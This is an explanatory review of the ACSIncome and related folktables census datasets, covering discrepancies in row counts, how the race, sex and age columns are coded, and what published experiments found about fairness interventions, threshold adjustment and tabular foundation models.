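
Papers give the size of the 2018 ACSIncome dataset as either 1,599,229 or 1,664,500 rows. The larger figure appears in the datasheet, on OpenML and in Fairlearn's *ACSIncome* guide. The smaller figure comes from *Retiring Adult*, whose appendix mentions a limit of 100,000 examples per state.

A limit on each state's whole file does not explain the gap, which is 65,271 rows. California alone has 195,665 rows, according to Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *ACSIncome*, so it would have lost 95,665. The numbers do work if the researchers first set aside 20% of each state for testing and then applied the limit to the remaining 80%:

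| State | Rows | Training rows (80%) | Rows above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 195,665 | 156,532 | 56,532 |
| Texas | 135,924 | 108,739 | 8,739 |
| Total | | | 65,271 |

The total matches the gap exactly. Only states with more than 125,000 rows lose any under this rule, which would also explain why ACSMobility, the smallest task, has the same count in both places.

The full 2018 dataset therefore has 1,664,500 rows, of which 1,599,229 remained after the researchers trimmed the two largest states for their experiments. Cruz and Hardt list sizes that match the trimmed counts. *Entropic Projection Alignment* uses the larger count but describes it as covering all available years, when it covers only 2018.

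The trimming rule cannot explain why the ACSEmployment count grew by more than 900,000. The current figure of 3,236,107 is about 1% of the US population in 2018, which is roughly everyone in PUMS, including children. The California count is similar in proportion, with Ganesh and colleagues, in *ACSEmployment* (2024), reporting 378,817 rows for a state of about 39.5 million people. They also list 16 features, while the original paper has 17. The version now in use appears to skip the age filter. Every child in it has a negative label that a model can predict from age alone, so accuracy figures from the two versions are not comparable.

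### The 255 versions and the years since 2018

Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. Researchers study distribution shift by training a model on one version and testing it on another. *ShapShift* (2026), a method for explaining why a model's predictions change between datasets, samples 50 of the 32,385 possible pairs per task. An average state has about 33,000 ACSIncome rows a year, a sixth of California's number. Ding and colleagues warn that some states contain very few people from certain ethnic groups.

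The *folktables* package has changed little since its release in August 2021. piwheels lists only one later version, from February 2023. The repository has moved to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt is now a director.

Starting with the 2019 data, the Census Bureau replaced RELP, one of ACSIncome's ten features, with RELSHIPP. Building the same task from later data requires translating the codes, which the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *acs_relshipp_to_relp* does in the statistics program Stata. The Bureau also redrew the PUMA boundaries in 2022, according to a discussion among users of tidycensus, a package for census data. ACSTravelTime uses the PUMAs where people live and work as features, so the same code can refer to different places before and after the change.

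These breaks may be one reason why papers from 2026 such as *DiffLTM* and *ShapShift* still use data from 2014 to 2018, although the Census Bureau published the 2024 one-year file in December 2025. In August 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) had no release date for the delayed 2025 estimates, because it was still working out how to comply with a new Commerce Department order on protecting respondents' privacy. On a forum for ACS users, Jarosz (2026) expected some unavoidable loss of detail. If the occupation or birthplace codes in PUMS become less detailed, a version of ACSIncome built on the new data would have coarser features than the 2018 one.

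## How race, sex and age are defined in ACS income experiments

ACSIncome records race in nine categories, sex in two and age in whole years. Most fairness metrics compare a few groups, often just two, so researchers have to choose which groups to compare. They have done this in several ways on the same survey rows, and the choice alone can determine whether a gap appears.

### What the race and sex columns record

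The race column, RAC1P, has nine values, which are numbered here as they are in the file. The Census Bureau's labels for people who reported a single race include the word "alone".

1. Only White
2. Only Black or African American
3. Only American Indian
4. Only Alaska Native
5. Both American Indian and Alaska Native, or either one with no tribe named, and no other race
6. Only Asian
7. Only Native Hawaiian or another Pacific Islander group
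8. Only a race that the form does not list ("Some Other Race")
9. More than one race

Some of these categories are much broader than others. American Indians and Alaska Natives have three codes, while a single code covers people of Chinese, Indian, Korean and Vietnamese descent. Code 9 groups people who are Black and White with people who are Asian and White. PUMS also has a separate yes-or-no variable for each race, which would distinguish these two groups, but ACSIncome does not include those variables.

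The SEX column is 1 for male and 2 for female. Several papers call it gender, and *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as perceived gender. However, the Census Bureau asks about sex, and the column does not record gender identity or how a person appears to others.

The ACS relies on respondents' answers, and one member of a household usually fills in the form for everyone, so a husband may have chosen his wife's race. Andrus and Villeneuve expect self-reported data to be more accurate than labels that an observer assigns or software infers. Many people decline to report such data, but this matters less in the ACS because the survey is mandatory. Self-reports are still not the right measure for every question. Pay discrimination by race, for example, depends on the race the employer perceives, which ACSIncome does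 not record.

### Hispanic origin is a separate question

The Census Bureau asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, and ACSIncome's ten features do not include the answer. A worker with Mexican parents can therefore appear under any RAC1P code. The place-of-birth column identifies people born in Mexico, but not U.S.-born people of Mexican descent.

The default columns omit Hispanic origin, so they cannot be used to measure the gap between Hispanic workers and others. The omission also affects comparisons between White and Black workers, because the "White alone" category includes Hispanic White workers. Suppose that 45% of non-Hispanic White workers and 25% of Hispanic White workers earn more than $50,000, and that a fifth of White workers are Hispanic. The rate for "White alone" is then 41%. If the rate for Black workers is 25%, the gap between White and Black workers is 16 points,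 compared with 20 points if only non-Hispanic White workers are counted.

People of Middle Eastern or North African origin are also hard to identify in the data. The Census Bureau (2024) found that they tend to report their identity within the White category when a form has no category for them. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026), they and Hispanic respondents also regularly tick "some other race" (code 8), so that code probably reflects the form's design as much as any shared background.

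In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets federal statistical standards, revised its directive to require a single combined question on race and ethnicity, with a new Middle Eastern or North African category (Census Bureau, *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey*, 2024). The evidence for the change includes a 2010 experiment on about 500,000 housing units. According to the League of Women Voters (2026), fewer people skipped the combined question than the separate ones.

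The ACS has not adopted the revision. In December 2025 the Bureau proposed introducing the combined question in 2027, according to The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on Puerto Rico Community Survey and ACS Revisions* (2025). Talking Points Memo reports that OMB then postponed agencies' deadline a second time, and that the Bureau said in May 2026 that the ACS would keep the 1997 standards. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026), in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, warns that the Bureau may also publish less data on race because of new Commerce Department limits on its privacy methods.

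A later switch to the new question would not change the 2014–2018 rows that folktables loads. But the White category would be smaller under it, because some people would move to the Hispanic or Middle Eastern categories. Gaps measured on the new data would not be comparable with gaps from the 2018 file, even if researchers kept the same coding.

### The codings researchers have used

*Retiring Adult* reports demographic parity as the positive prediction rate for White people minus the rate for Black people. Cruz and Hardt keep only what they describe as the four largest groups, then repeat the experiments with only the two largest. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* compares White people with everyone else. The table shows where each coding puts the nine RAC1P values.

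| Survey category | *Retiring Adult* | Cruz and Hardt | *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* |
|---|---|---|---|
| White alone | White | White | White |
| Black or African American alone | Black | Black | Non-White |
| Asian alone | Outside the gap | Asian | Non-White |
| Some Other Race alone | Outside the gap | Other | Non-White |
| Two or More Races | Outside the gap | Absent | Non-White |
| American Indian, Alaska Native or Pacific Islander (codes 3, 4, 5 and 7) | Outside the gap | Absent | Non-White |

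In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, "Other" includes only people who chose Some Other Race alone, many of whom are probably Hispanic. People of two or more races are not in any of the groups.

Cruz and Hardt also define a violation as the largest difference in error rates between any two groups. For a given set of predictions, adding a group can raise that maximum but cannot lower it. A limit of 0.1 on the violation is therefore stricter with four groups than with two.

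Other researchers, including Ganesh and colleagues, use sex alone. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) does so with 16,337 rows from Utah and moves the income threshold to the state's median, about $38,000. Using only sex puts every row in one of two large groups, so no group has to be merged or left out, but it hides differences among women and among men. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* measures disparities by race and by sex separately, so a disparity that mainly affects Black women would look smaller in both measurements.

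Age has no natural groups, so researchers who want two groups have to pick a cutoff, such as 40, the age at which US employment law begins to protect workers from age discrimination. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, keep age as a number and predict income itself instead of whether it exceeds a threshold. They argue that machine learning researchers often sort continuous attributes into categories for algorithmic convenience.

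Ordinary demographic parity compares groups, so Störck and colleagues use other measures for age. One compares the average prediction for people around each age with the average for everyone. Another is the strongest correlation between any function of the prediction and any function of age, which is zero only if prediction and age are independent.

Their experiment on ACSIncome suggests why a single age cutoff is a poor substitute for exact age. They tried to remove information about age in two ways, one that handles only linear relationships and one that also handles nonlinear ones. With the linear method, prediction errors kept growing after the fairness measures had stopped improving, while the nonlinear method continued to improve fairness. This fits the usual pattern of earnings, which rise for much of a working life and then level off or fall. A cutoff at 40 would put people in their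 fifties, who are often near their peak earnings, in the same group as people of 70 who work a few hours a week.

### How the coding changes the gap

In an invented example, a model predicts which of 1,000 workers earn more than $50,000.

| Group | People | Positive predictions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Black | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Asian | 200 | 110 | 55% |

The rate for a merged group is the average of its members' rates, weighted by size. For Black and Asian workers together it is

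$$\frac{200 \times 0.25 + 200 \times 0.55}{400} = 0.40$$

which is exactly the White rate. The same 400 positive predictions therefore give four different answers:

| Coding | Rates compared | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| White against everyone else | 40% and 40% | 0 points |
| White against Black only | 40% and 25% | 15 points |
| Black against everyone else | 25% and 43.75% | 18.75 points |
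| Three groups, highest against lowest | 55% and 25% | 30 points |

Whether the model meets the four-fifths rule also depends on how race is coded. If the groups are White and everyone else, their selection rates are equal and the model passes. With three groups, it fails because the Black selection rate is only 45% of the Asian rate.

A fairness intervention works with whatever groups the researcher supplies. If those groups are White and non-White, a post-processing method that enforces demographic parity would make no correction here, and 25% of Black workers would still get positive predictions.

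The merged gap also depends on the make-up of the population. With the same three rates, if 300 of the 400 non-White workers are Black and 100 are Asian, the non-White rate is 32.5%, which is 7.5 points below the White rate. If 100 are Black and 300 are Asian, the non-White rate is 47.5%, which is 7.5 points above it. A study that compares states with this coding could find large differences between them even if each racial group's rate were the same in every state.

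Published gaps on ACSIncome differ in the direction the example suggests. Before any intervention, *Retiring Adult* reports a gap of 17.7 points between White and Black people nationwide. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* reports a gap of 5.8 points between White and non-White people in California, Texas and New York, for a model trained without privacy protection. How race is coded is probably not the whole reason, since the experiments also use different models and states, and the second withholds race and sex from the model. The second paper's gap between men and women, 9.7 points, is larger than its gap by race, but comparing White and Black workers in the same three states might well reverse that order.

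### Why researchers end up with two groups

Software is one reason experiments use binary protected attributes. Angelozzi and Arcolezi built their benchmark on the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, which they say natively supports only binary protected attributes and binary labels across all its interventions. Some methods can handle more than two groups. For example, Cruz and Hardt ran the in-processing method ExpGrad with four racial groups.

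Computing limits can also restrict which rows a study uses, and therefore which groups are available. Störck and colleagues chose Montana to keep the computation manageable, because their method stores a number for every pair of people in the data. California's 195,665 rows would require about 38 billion numbers.

In most states, the test set has too few people from small groups to estimate their rates precisely. A 20% test set from an average state has about 6,600 rows, so a group that makes up 1% of the state has about 66 people in it. If 30% of them get a positive prediction, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about plus or minus 11 points. Equal opportunity counts only the high earners, perhaps 20 people, and the margin can be about 22 points. Ding and colleagues warn in their datasheet that testing on so few people can give the illusion of "checking a box" for fairness.

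Researchers also reuse earlier codings. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, for example, codes race as White or non-White on both Adult and ACSIncome. This makes results on the two datasets easier to compare, but it applies a coding used on Adult, which has few Asian respondents, to states that have many.

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, looked for the reasons researchers give for their choice of racial categories. They read 60 papers on fairness and race from the first three years of FAccT, a leading conference in the field. Of these, 24 defined specific racial categories, in 14 different ways. Eleven compared Black with White people or used closely related labels, three compared White with non-White, and two compared Black with non-Black. None used the exact categories of the US census.

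Only nine of the 24 papers gave a reason for their choice. Some authors kept the categories in their data, some needed two groups for an algorithm, and some merged small groups to get more reliable statistics. Only three papers explained how they handled multiracial people: one gave them their own category, one put them in "other" and one excluded them. The sample ends in 2020, a year before ACSIncome appeared, so it doesn't cover research on that dataset, but the codings above are of the same kinds.

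### Whether to merge

The case for merging racial groups is mainly statistical. When a gap has an 11-point margin of error, researchers cannot tell a good intervention from a useless one and may end up ranking methods by noise. Ganesh and colleagues trained the same neural network 50 times on ACSIncome, changing only the random starting point and the order of the training data. Overall performance stayed fairly stable while the fairness score varied widely, which they traced to unstable predictions for under-represented groups. Larger groups should reduce this problem, but the experiment compared men with women, which suggests that merging racial groups would not remove it.

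Merging race groups also keeps everyone in the data. The alternative, used in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, is to drop the smaller groups, which leaves a method untested on American Indians and people of two or more races.

Merging groups can make an estimate more precise but less useful, because it may no longer measure the gap the researcher cares about. In the invented example, more data would only make the researcher more certain that the gap is zero. The risk is greatest when some people in the merged group do better than the reference group and others do worse, which is likely for "non-White" wherever many Asian workers have high incomes. Merging groups with similar rates, such as the three codes for American Indians and Alaska Natives, probably does much less harm, and a researcher can check the rates in the training data first.

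Some critics object to the racial categories themselves, as well as to merging them. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) contends that racial categories are rankings of social status, which analysts wrongly treat as neutral labels. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that treating race as a fixed attribute of a person can hide the institutions that produce inequality. On this view, even using all nine RAC1P codes would be inadequate. This is a strong argument against reading a gap in ACSIncome as a measurement of racism. It is less helpful for choosing a benchmark's columns, though it is a reason to use groups with a shared history of unequal treatment, and "non-White" fits that description poorly.

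Abdu and colleagues object when papers do not explain their choice of groups. They accept that the groups vary between papers, because different settings can call for different groups. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) proposes a standard form, CIRCSheets, on which developers record how they chose their categories and how they assigned people to them.

Researchers using ACS data can often avoid choosing between noisy small groups and misleading large ones by pooling a state's data from all five years. In the earlier example, this would raise the group from 66 people to about 330 and cut the margin of error from 11 points to about 5. However, the $50,000 threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so it represents a slightly different real income each year.

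## What experiments on the ACS data found

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding and colleagues used ACSIncome to test whether a fairness result from one place or year holds in another. They randomly split each state's 2018 rows into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Their base model was a gradient boosted model with only five decision trees, which beat logistic regression and random forests in their trials. They combined it with the three interventions from their experiments on 1994 data: Learning Fair Representations, ExpGrad and group-specific thresholds. They mainly enforced demographic parity between White and Black people, and repeated several experiments for equal opportunity. The settings for Learning Fair Representations came from a software tutorial on UCI Adult, so careful tuning might improve its results.

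### What parity costs in different states

Ding and colleagues first trained a separate model in each state and measured its accuracy and parity gap before and after each intervention. Learning Fair Representations reduced the gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Group-specific thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. A researcher who tested on a single state could therefore report that parity requires a small or a large loss of accuracy, depending on the state.

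The Black share of each state's workforce probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a model gives positive predictions to 35% of White workers and 20% of Black workers. Lowering the cutoff for Black workers until their rate reaches 35% changes the prediction for 15% of them. If Black workers are 2% of the state's workforce, that is 0.3% of all predictions, so accuracy can fall by at most 0.3 percentage points. If they are 30% of the workforce, accuracy can fall by at most 4.5 points. The actual loss would be smaller, because some of the new positive predictions would be right, but it could still be many times the loss in the first state.

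Small groups also make some results nearly uninformative. Maine and Hawaii both have few Black residents. In Maine, none of the three interventions visibly changed accuracy or the equal opportunity gap, and in Hawaii, Learning Fair Representations changed nothing under either criterion.

### Moving a model to another state

Next, the researchers trained a model on data from one state and tested it in all 50, first without any intervention and then with thresholds that enforced parity in the training state. Accuracy and the parity gap varied widely between test states, and either could rise or fall. A model that satisfied parity in its training state often violated it elsewhere.

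This is to be expected, because the thresholds equalize positive prediction rates for each group's mix of jobs, ages and education in the training state. In another state the mix is different, so the same two thresholds produce different rates.

Later studies found the same problem with other criteria and tasks. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models on data from 80,000 Californians, tuned them on three other states and tested them on 11 more, where White people make up 68% to 95% of residents. It set a limit on the difference in error rates between groups. A post-processed model and a model trained with a fairness constraint both exceeded the limit in all 11 states. The paper's own method, designed for changing populations, stayed closest to the limit.

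*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* includes a similar test on ACSPublicCoverage, with training in California and testing in eight states. Three existing fairness methods gave almost the same results as a plain model in every state. The paper's new method was the fairest in all eight, but it had worse F1 scores, a measure that combines missed positives and false alarms, in Florida, Georgia and Texas. Public coverage is much less common in those three states, probably because none of them had expanded Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes.

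The method in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) uses ACS data from one state to estimate a quantity for another, with a confidence interval. It improved on simpler reweighting, most of all for Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee, but its intervals still missed the true value too often for California, New York and Tennessee. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests its method on transfers between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan.

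### From 2014 to 2018

The models transferred much better across years than across places. Ding and colleagues trained on national data from 2014 and tested on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap stayed essentially constant, both for the plain model and after each of the three interventions. The equal opportunity gap was equally stable, and most of the related tasks showed the same pattern.

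The researchers left the reason open, but inflation may be part of it. The $50,000 threshold lost about 6% of its real value over the period, so more people crossed it each year, and a model trained on 2014 data would miss some of them. Those errors lower accuracy but affect both groups in the same direction. The test is also easy, since national data from two nearby years describe nearly the same population.

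Two later papers also found that place matters more than time. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) measured the distance between pairs of ACS datasets, based on how much one would have to move the rows of one dataset to obtain the other. Datasets from different years between 2015 and 2021 were closer together than datasets from different places. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (2023) transferred models from 2016 to 2018 and from Michigan to California. On ACSIncome, results varied more from run to run for the transfer between states, with every method.

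### One national model or one for each state

Ding and colleagues compared two ways to seek parity across the country. One is to train a single model and correct it nationally, and the other is to train and correct a model in each state. In the table, a positive gap favors White people over Black people.

| Model | National accuracy | National gap | State-by-state accuracy | State-by-state gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
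| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learning Fair Representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Group-specific thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The 95% margins of error are about 0.1 points for accuracy and 0.2 to 0.3 for the gap. Training a separate model for each state gave better results in every row, but the plain model gained as much accuracy as the corrected ones, so most of the benefit seems to come from having state models. ACSIncome has no column for state, so a national model makes the same prediction for a nurse in Mississippi as for an otherwise identical nurse in Massachusetts. Adding that column might recover some of the difference.

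The gap of −0.6 points appears even though the researchers enforced parity within each state. Black and White workers are spread differently across the states, so equal rates within every state can still produce unequal national rates. A national correction can also leave gaps within individual states.

The thresholds seem to reduce accuracy more than they should here. If about a tenth of the rows are Black workers, closing a 17.7-point gap by lowering only their cutoff changes about 1.8% of all predictions. Accuracy could then fall by at most 1.8 points, and realistically by much less, but it fell by 2.5. The software probably changed more predictions than necessary, or the wrong ones. The accuracy losses that *Retiring Adult* reports for individual states may be too large for the same reason.

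### More data and 24 more years

A common remedy for unequal error rates is to collect more or newer data. Ding and colleagues compared a boosted tree model on IPUMS Adult, their reconstruction of the 1994 file, with one on ACSIncome.

| Data | Rows | Accuracy | True positive rate, White | True positive rate, Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPUMS Adult, 1994 | 49,531 | 86.4% | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 points |
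| ACSIncome, 2018 | 1,599,229 | 80.8% | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 points |

The disparity was larger with 32 times as many rows, but this is weak evidence that more data widens it. The 1994 file has only about 560 Black high earners, and if 30% of them were in the test set, the margin of error on the Black true positive rate is about 7 or 8 points. The two datasets also differ in their columns, their measure of income and the real value of $50,000. It is safer to conclude only that a much larger dataset did not remove the disparity.

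The researchers' explanation is that nobody can predict income without error from these features, because two people with the same features can have different incomes. The lowest error rate any model could reach with the given features is called the Bayes error, and on ACSIncome it is almost certainly well above zero. Face images differ because a photograph usually contains the information needed for the right answer, so enough data can bring every group's error rate close to zero. When IBM collected a more diverse set of face images, it reported a tenfold drop in errors on darker-skinned women.

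An invented example shows how this produces a gap. In one of two kinds of job, 70% of workers earn more than $50,000, and in the other, 30% do. The job is the only feature, so the most accurate model predicts a high income for everyone in the first job and no one in the second.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in the first job | 60 | 30 |
| Workers in the second job | 40 | 70 |
| High earners | 54 | 42 |
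| High earners the model finds | 42 | 21 |
| True positive rate | 78% | 50% |

The model ignores group membership and is as accurate as possible, yet it finds a much smaller share of the high earners in group b, because half of those high earners work in the second job. A million more rows would only make the estimates of the 70% and the 30% more precise.

### Other choices that move the gap

The choice of groups matters as much on real data as in the previous section's invented example. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) used the 195,665 California rows with five groups: White, Hispanic, Asian, Black and Other. Its boosted tree model did not use race or ethnicity and was 82.2% accurate, but the highest and lowest groups' positive prediction rates were 35.3 percentage points apart, twice the national gap between White and Black people in *Retiring Adult*.

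The income threshold also affects the size of the gaps on ACSIncome, as it did on the 1994 data. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, varied the threshold from the 10th to the 90th percentile of income and found the largest gaps near the median. They therefore advise practitioners to avoid median splits. This advice is questionable for a benchmark, because a threshold chosen to give small gaps makes it harder to see whether an intervention works.

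One study focused mainly on anonymization. It coarsened or removed survey answers until every row looked the same as at least k − 1 others (k-anonymity), and also tested two stricter variants. On ACSIncome, at least two of the three group fairness measures got worse, whether the comparison was by gender or by race. Anonymization merges rare combinations of answers, which are more common in small groups.

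With neural networks, the gap also varies from one training run to the next, as the previous section described. Ganesh and colleagues tested two causes of this variation, the order of the training data and the network's starting weights. When they fixed the order and changed only the starting weights, the fairness scores of different runs rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they fixed the starting weights and changed the order, the correlation was 0.04. Order matters because the last few batches of data have the most influence on the scores. Predictions for high-earning women, the smallest group, changed most often from one pass through the data to the next.

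A developer could exploit the effect of data order on fairness. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished models for one more pass on the same data, with a balanced mix of high-earning and low-earning women at the end. This made the models about as fair as established interventions did. An unfavorable order made them much less fair with little effect on overall performance. A single fairness score from a neural network on ACSIncome is therefore poor evidence. The researchers suggest measuring fairness after each of many passes in one training run, which gave almost the same spread of scores as 200 separate runs.

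### The conjecture about thresholds

Ding and colleagues conjecture at the end of *Retiring Adult* that, on any of the ACS tasks, no method for demographic parity or equal error rates will beat threshold adjustment applied to the scores of the best known unconstrained model.

They rely on the theorem by Hardt and colleagues that adjusting near-optimal scores gives near-optimal predictions under equalized odds.

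Suppose, for simplicity, that each score is the true probability that a person with those features is a high earner. A positive prediction then has the same expected effect on accuracy and the group's error rates for any two people in the same group with the same score, so a fair rule only needs to decide how many people to select at each score in each group. Selecting the highest scores first finds the most high earners for a given number of positive predictions. This amounts to a cutoff for each group, or sometimes a mix of two cutoffs under equalized odds.

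The second premise, which is empirical, is that a well-tuned ensemble of trees comes close to the Bayes error on these tasks. Nobody knows the Bayes error of ACSIncome, so researchers can only look for signs that more powerful models no longer improve accuracy. In the California experiment above, logistic regression reached 81.8% accuracy, within half a percentage point of boosted trees. That suggests accuracy is near its ceiling, although the two models could also share a weakness.

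The conjecture concerns accuracy and does not address which group benefits. In the example with two jobs, the model is correct for 140 of 200 people. The most accurate way to equalize the true positive rates is to withdraw the positive prediction from about 21 people in group a, chosen at random. Both rates are then 50%, and the model is correct for 131 people. Raising group b's rate to 78% instead would leave the model correct for only 124. Optimizing the thresholds for accuracy would therefore lead to the first option, which does nothing for group b.

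### Eleven thousand models

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt tested the conjecture at large scale for equalized odds. They argued that two errors had distorted the comparisons in the many papers that claimed to beat threshold adjustment.

One error concerned the underlying models. If a new method uses a stronger model than the threshold baseline does, it may win for that reason alone. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each fairness-trained model. They keep its scores, discard its decisions and choose the cutoff for each group that gives the fewest errors, with no fairness constraint. The result shows how accurate the model could have been without the constraint. For a model whose scores are calibrated in each group, the best cutoff is the same for everyone. A person with score t is a high earner with probability t, so a positive prediction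 has an expected cost of (1 − t) times the cost of a false positive, and a negative prediction has an expected cost of t times the cost of a false negative. The two are equal at

$$t = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}$$

which is 0.5 if both errors cost the same. Fairness training pushes scores away from calibration, and unprocessing largely reverses that.

The other error was comparing methods with different tolerances for unequal error rates. Standard threshold software enforced exactly equal error rates, while most competing methods enforced only approximately equal ones. A method that tolerates a violation of 0.05 can look more accurate just because its constraint is looser. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of threshold adjustment that accepts any tolerance r. It uses a linear program to choose each group's false positive and true positive rates from those the group's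 scores allow, minimizing total errors while keeping the groups' rates within r of each other.

"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" compared 20 algorithms: four ordinary models and 16 combinations of a model with a pre-processing or in-processing method. The researchers trained each algorithm 50 times with different random settings, which made 1,000 models per dataset. They used 11 datasets, made up of the five ACS tasks with four racial groups, the same five tasks with two groups, and a medical survey. Training the 11,000 models took about 20,500 hours of processor time. For each dataset, the researchers picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without looking at fairness. They then adjusted its thresholds to meet each fairness tolerance, in steps of 0.01, and plotted the results on held-out data against all the other models.

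In all 11 settings, the thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. ExpGrad and FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to boosted trees, were the best competing methods. Learning Fair Representations reached small fairness violations only by losing a lot of accuracy. ExpGrad also took about ten times as long to train as a plain boosted tree, while solving the linear program took seconds.

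On ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage, the best scores came from a plain boosted tree model. On the other three tasks, they came from a boosted tree combined with a fairness method, after Cruz and Hardt had unprocessed it. Fairness training can therefore produce slightly better scores, perhaps because it uses more computation. The practical advice is still to adjust thresholds, but on the most accurate scores available, whether or not a fairness method produced them.

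The experiments also show which tasks make useful benchmarks. With four racial groups, the most accurate model on ACSIncome had an equalized odds violation of 0.38. With only White and Black people, it was 0.16. On ACSMobility and ACSEmployment, the violation with two groups was below 0.01 before any intervention, so a fairness method has almost nothing to correct on those tasks.

### Where thresholds may not be best

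Cruz and Hardt note that they tested only tabular data, and that models of images or text may be much further from the best possible scores. The medical survey, with 49,075 rows, gave the widest confidence intervals, and they suspect that scores on small datasets are also further from optimal. Theorists have also constructed cases in which threshold adjustment is not the best method, though Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their 11,000 models.

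The experiments also tested only equalized odds, so the half of the conjecture about demographic parity remains open. They covered only methods with working public code, and race was the protected attribute in every ACS run. Training and test rows came from the same national sample, so the results don't show how the methods would perform when moved to another state, where thresholds did badly.

Thresholds that balance one pair of groups can hurt people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports results for the worst-off group defined by a combination of attributes, such as Black women. After threshold adjustment for equalized odds, accuracy for that group was 13.3 points lower on average. Balanced accuracy, which gives high earners and low earners equal weight in a task like ACSIncome, fell by only 3.2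 points. Part of the larger drop is a side effect of tuning the thresholds for balanced accuracy.

Newer theory supports the conjecture but also shows that a good in-processing method could match thresholding. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that, with several protected attributes, the most accurate fair classifier under two parity measures is the best unconstrained classifier with a corrected threshold, where the correction can differ from person to person. The paper also shows that training with suitable weights on each kind of error leads to the same classifier.

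*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined two methods on ACSIncome, training models with a fairness penalty (in-processing) and then adjusting their outputs (post-processing). The combination generally performed somewhere between the two methods used alone, so it offered little advantage. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested interventions on synthetic data made under differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's record affects the output much. Post-processing gave the best balance of accuracy with demographic parity and equal opportunity. It remained best when they tuned the in-processing methods and when they set the thresholds without access to real held-out data.

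### Foundation models for tables

Since 2023, tabular foundation models have begun to replace boosted trees on small tables. These are neural networks that have already trained on a huge number of tables. Given some labeled rows and some unlabeled ones, they predict the missing labels in one pass with no further training. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built one with fairness included from the start.

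The FairTFM model learned from 300,000 synthetic tables. In each table, the training program picked one column at random as the protected attribute. One part of the network learned to predict the target, while a second part learned to predict the protected attribute from the network's internal representation. The program reversed the second part's learning signal before it reached the rest of the network, which pushed the network to discard information about the attribute. A weight, λ, sets the strength of that pressure. Users of the finished model mark the protected column in the labeled rows but do not need its values for the people whose outcomes they want to predict.

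Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks, made by combining the five ACS tasks, eight states and three protected attributes: gender, race (Black and White people only) and age (under or over 25). The table gives averages over all 120 tasks, with gaps in percentage points. TabPFNv2.5 is a leading tabular foundation model with no fairness training, XGBoost is a standard boosted tree package, and FairPFN is an earlier foundation model designed to satisfy a causal definition of fairness.

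| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 4.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 | 2.5 |

The reductions in the gaps are large, but so are the losses in accuracy. For comparison, a model that predicts the more common label for everyone has no gap and averages about 64% accuracy on the five national tasks. Replacing a random half of TabPFNv2.5's predictions with that label would halve all three gaps and give an accuracy of around 70.5%. This mixture would be about as fair as FairTFM with λ = 25 on demographic parity and equalized odds, and more accurate. FairTFM does clearly better on equal opportunity.

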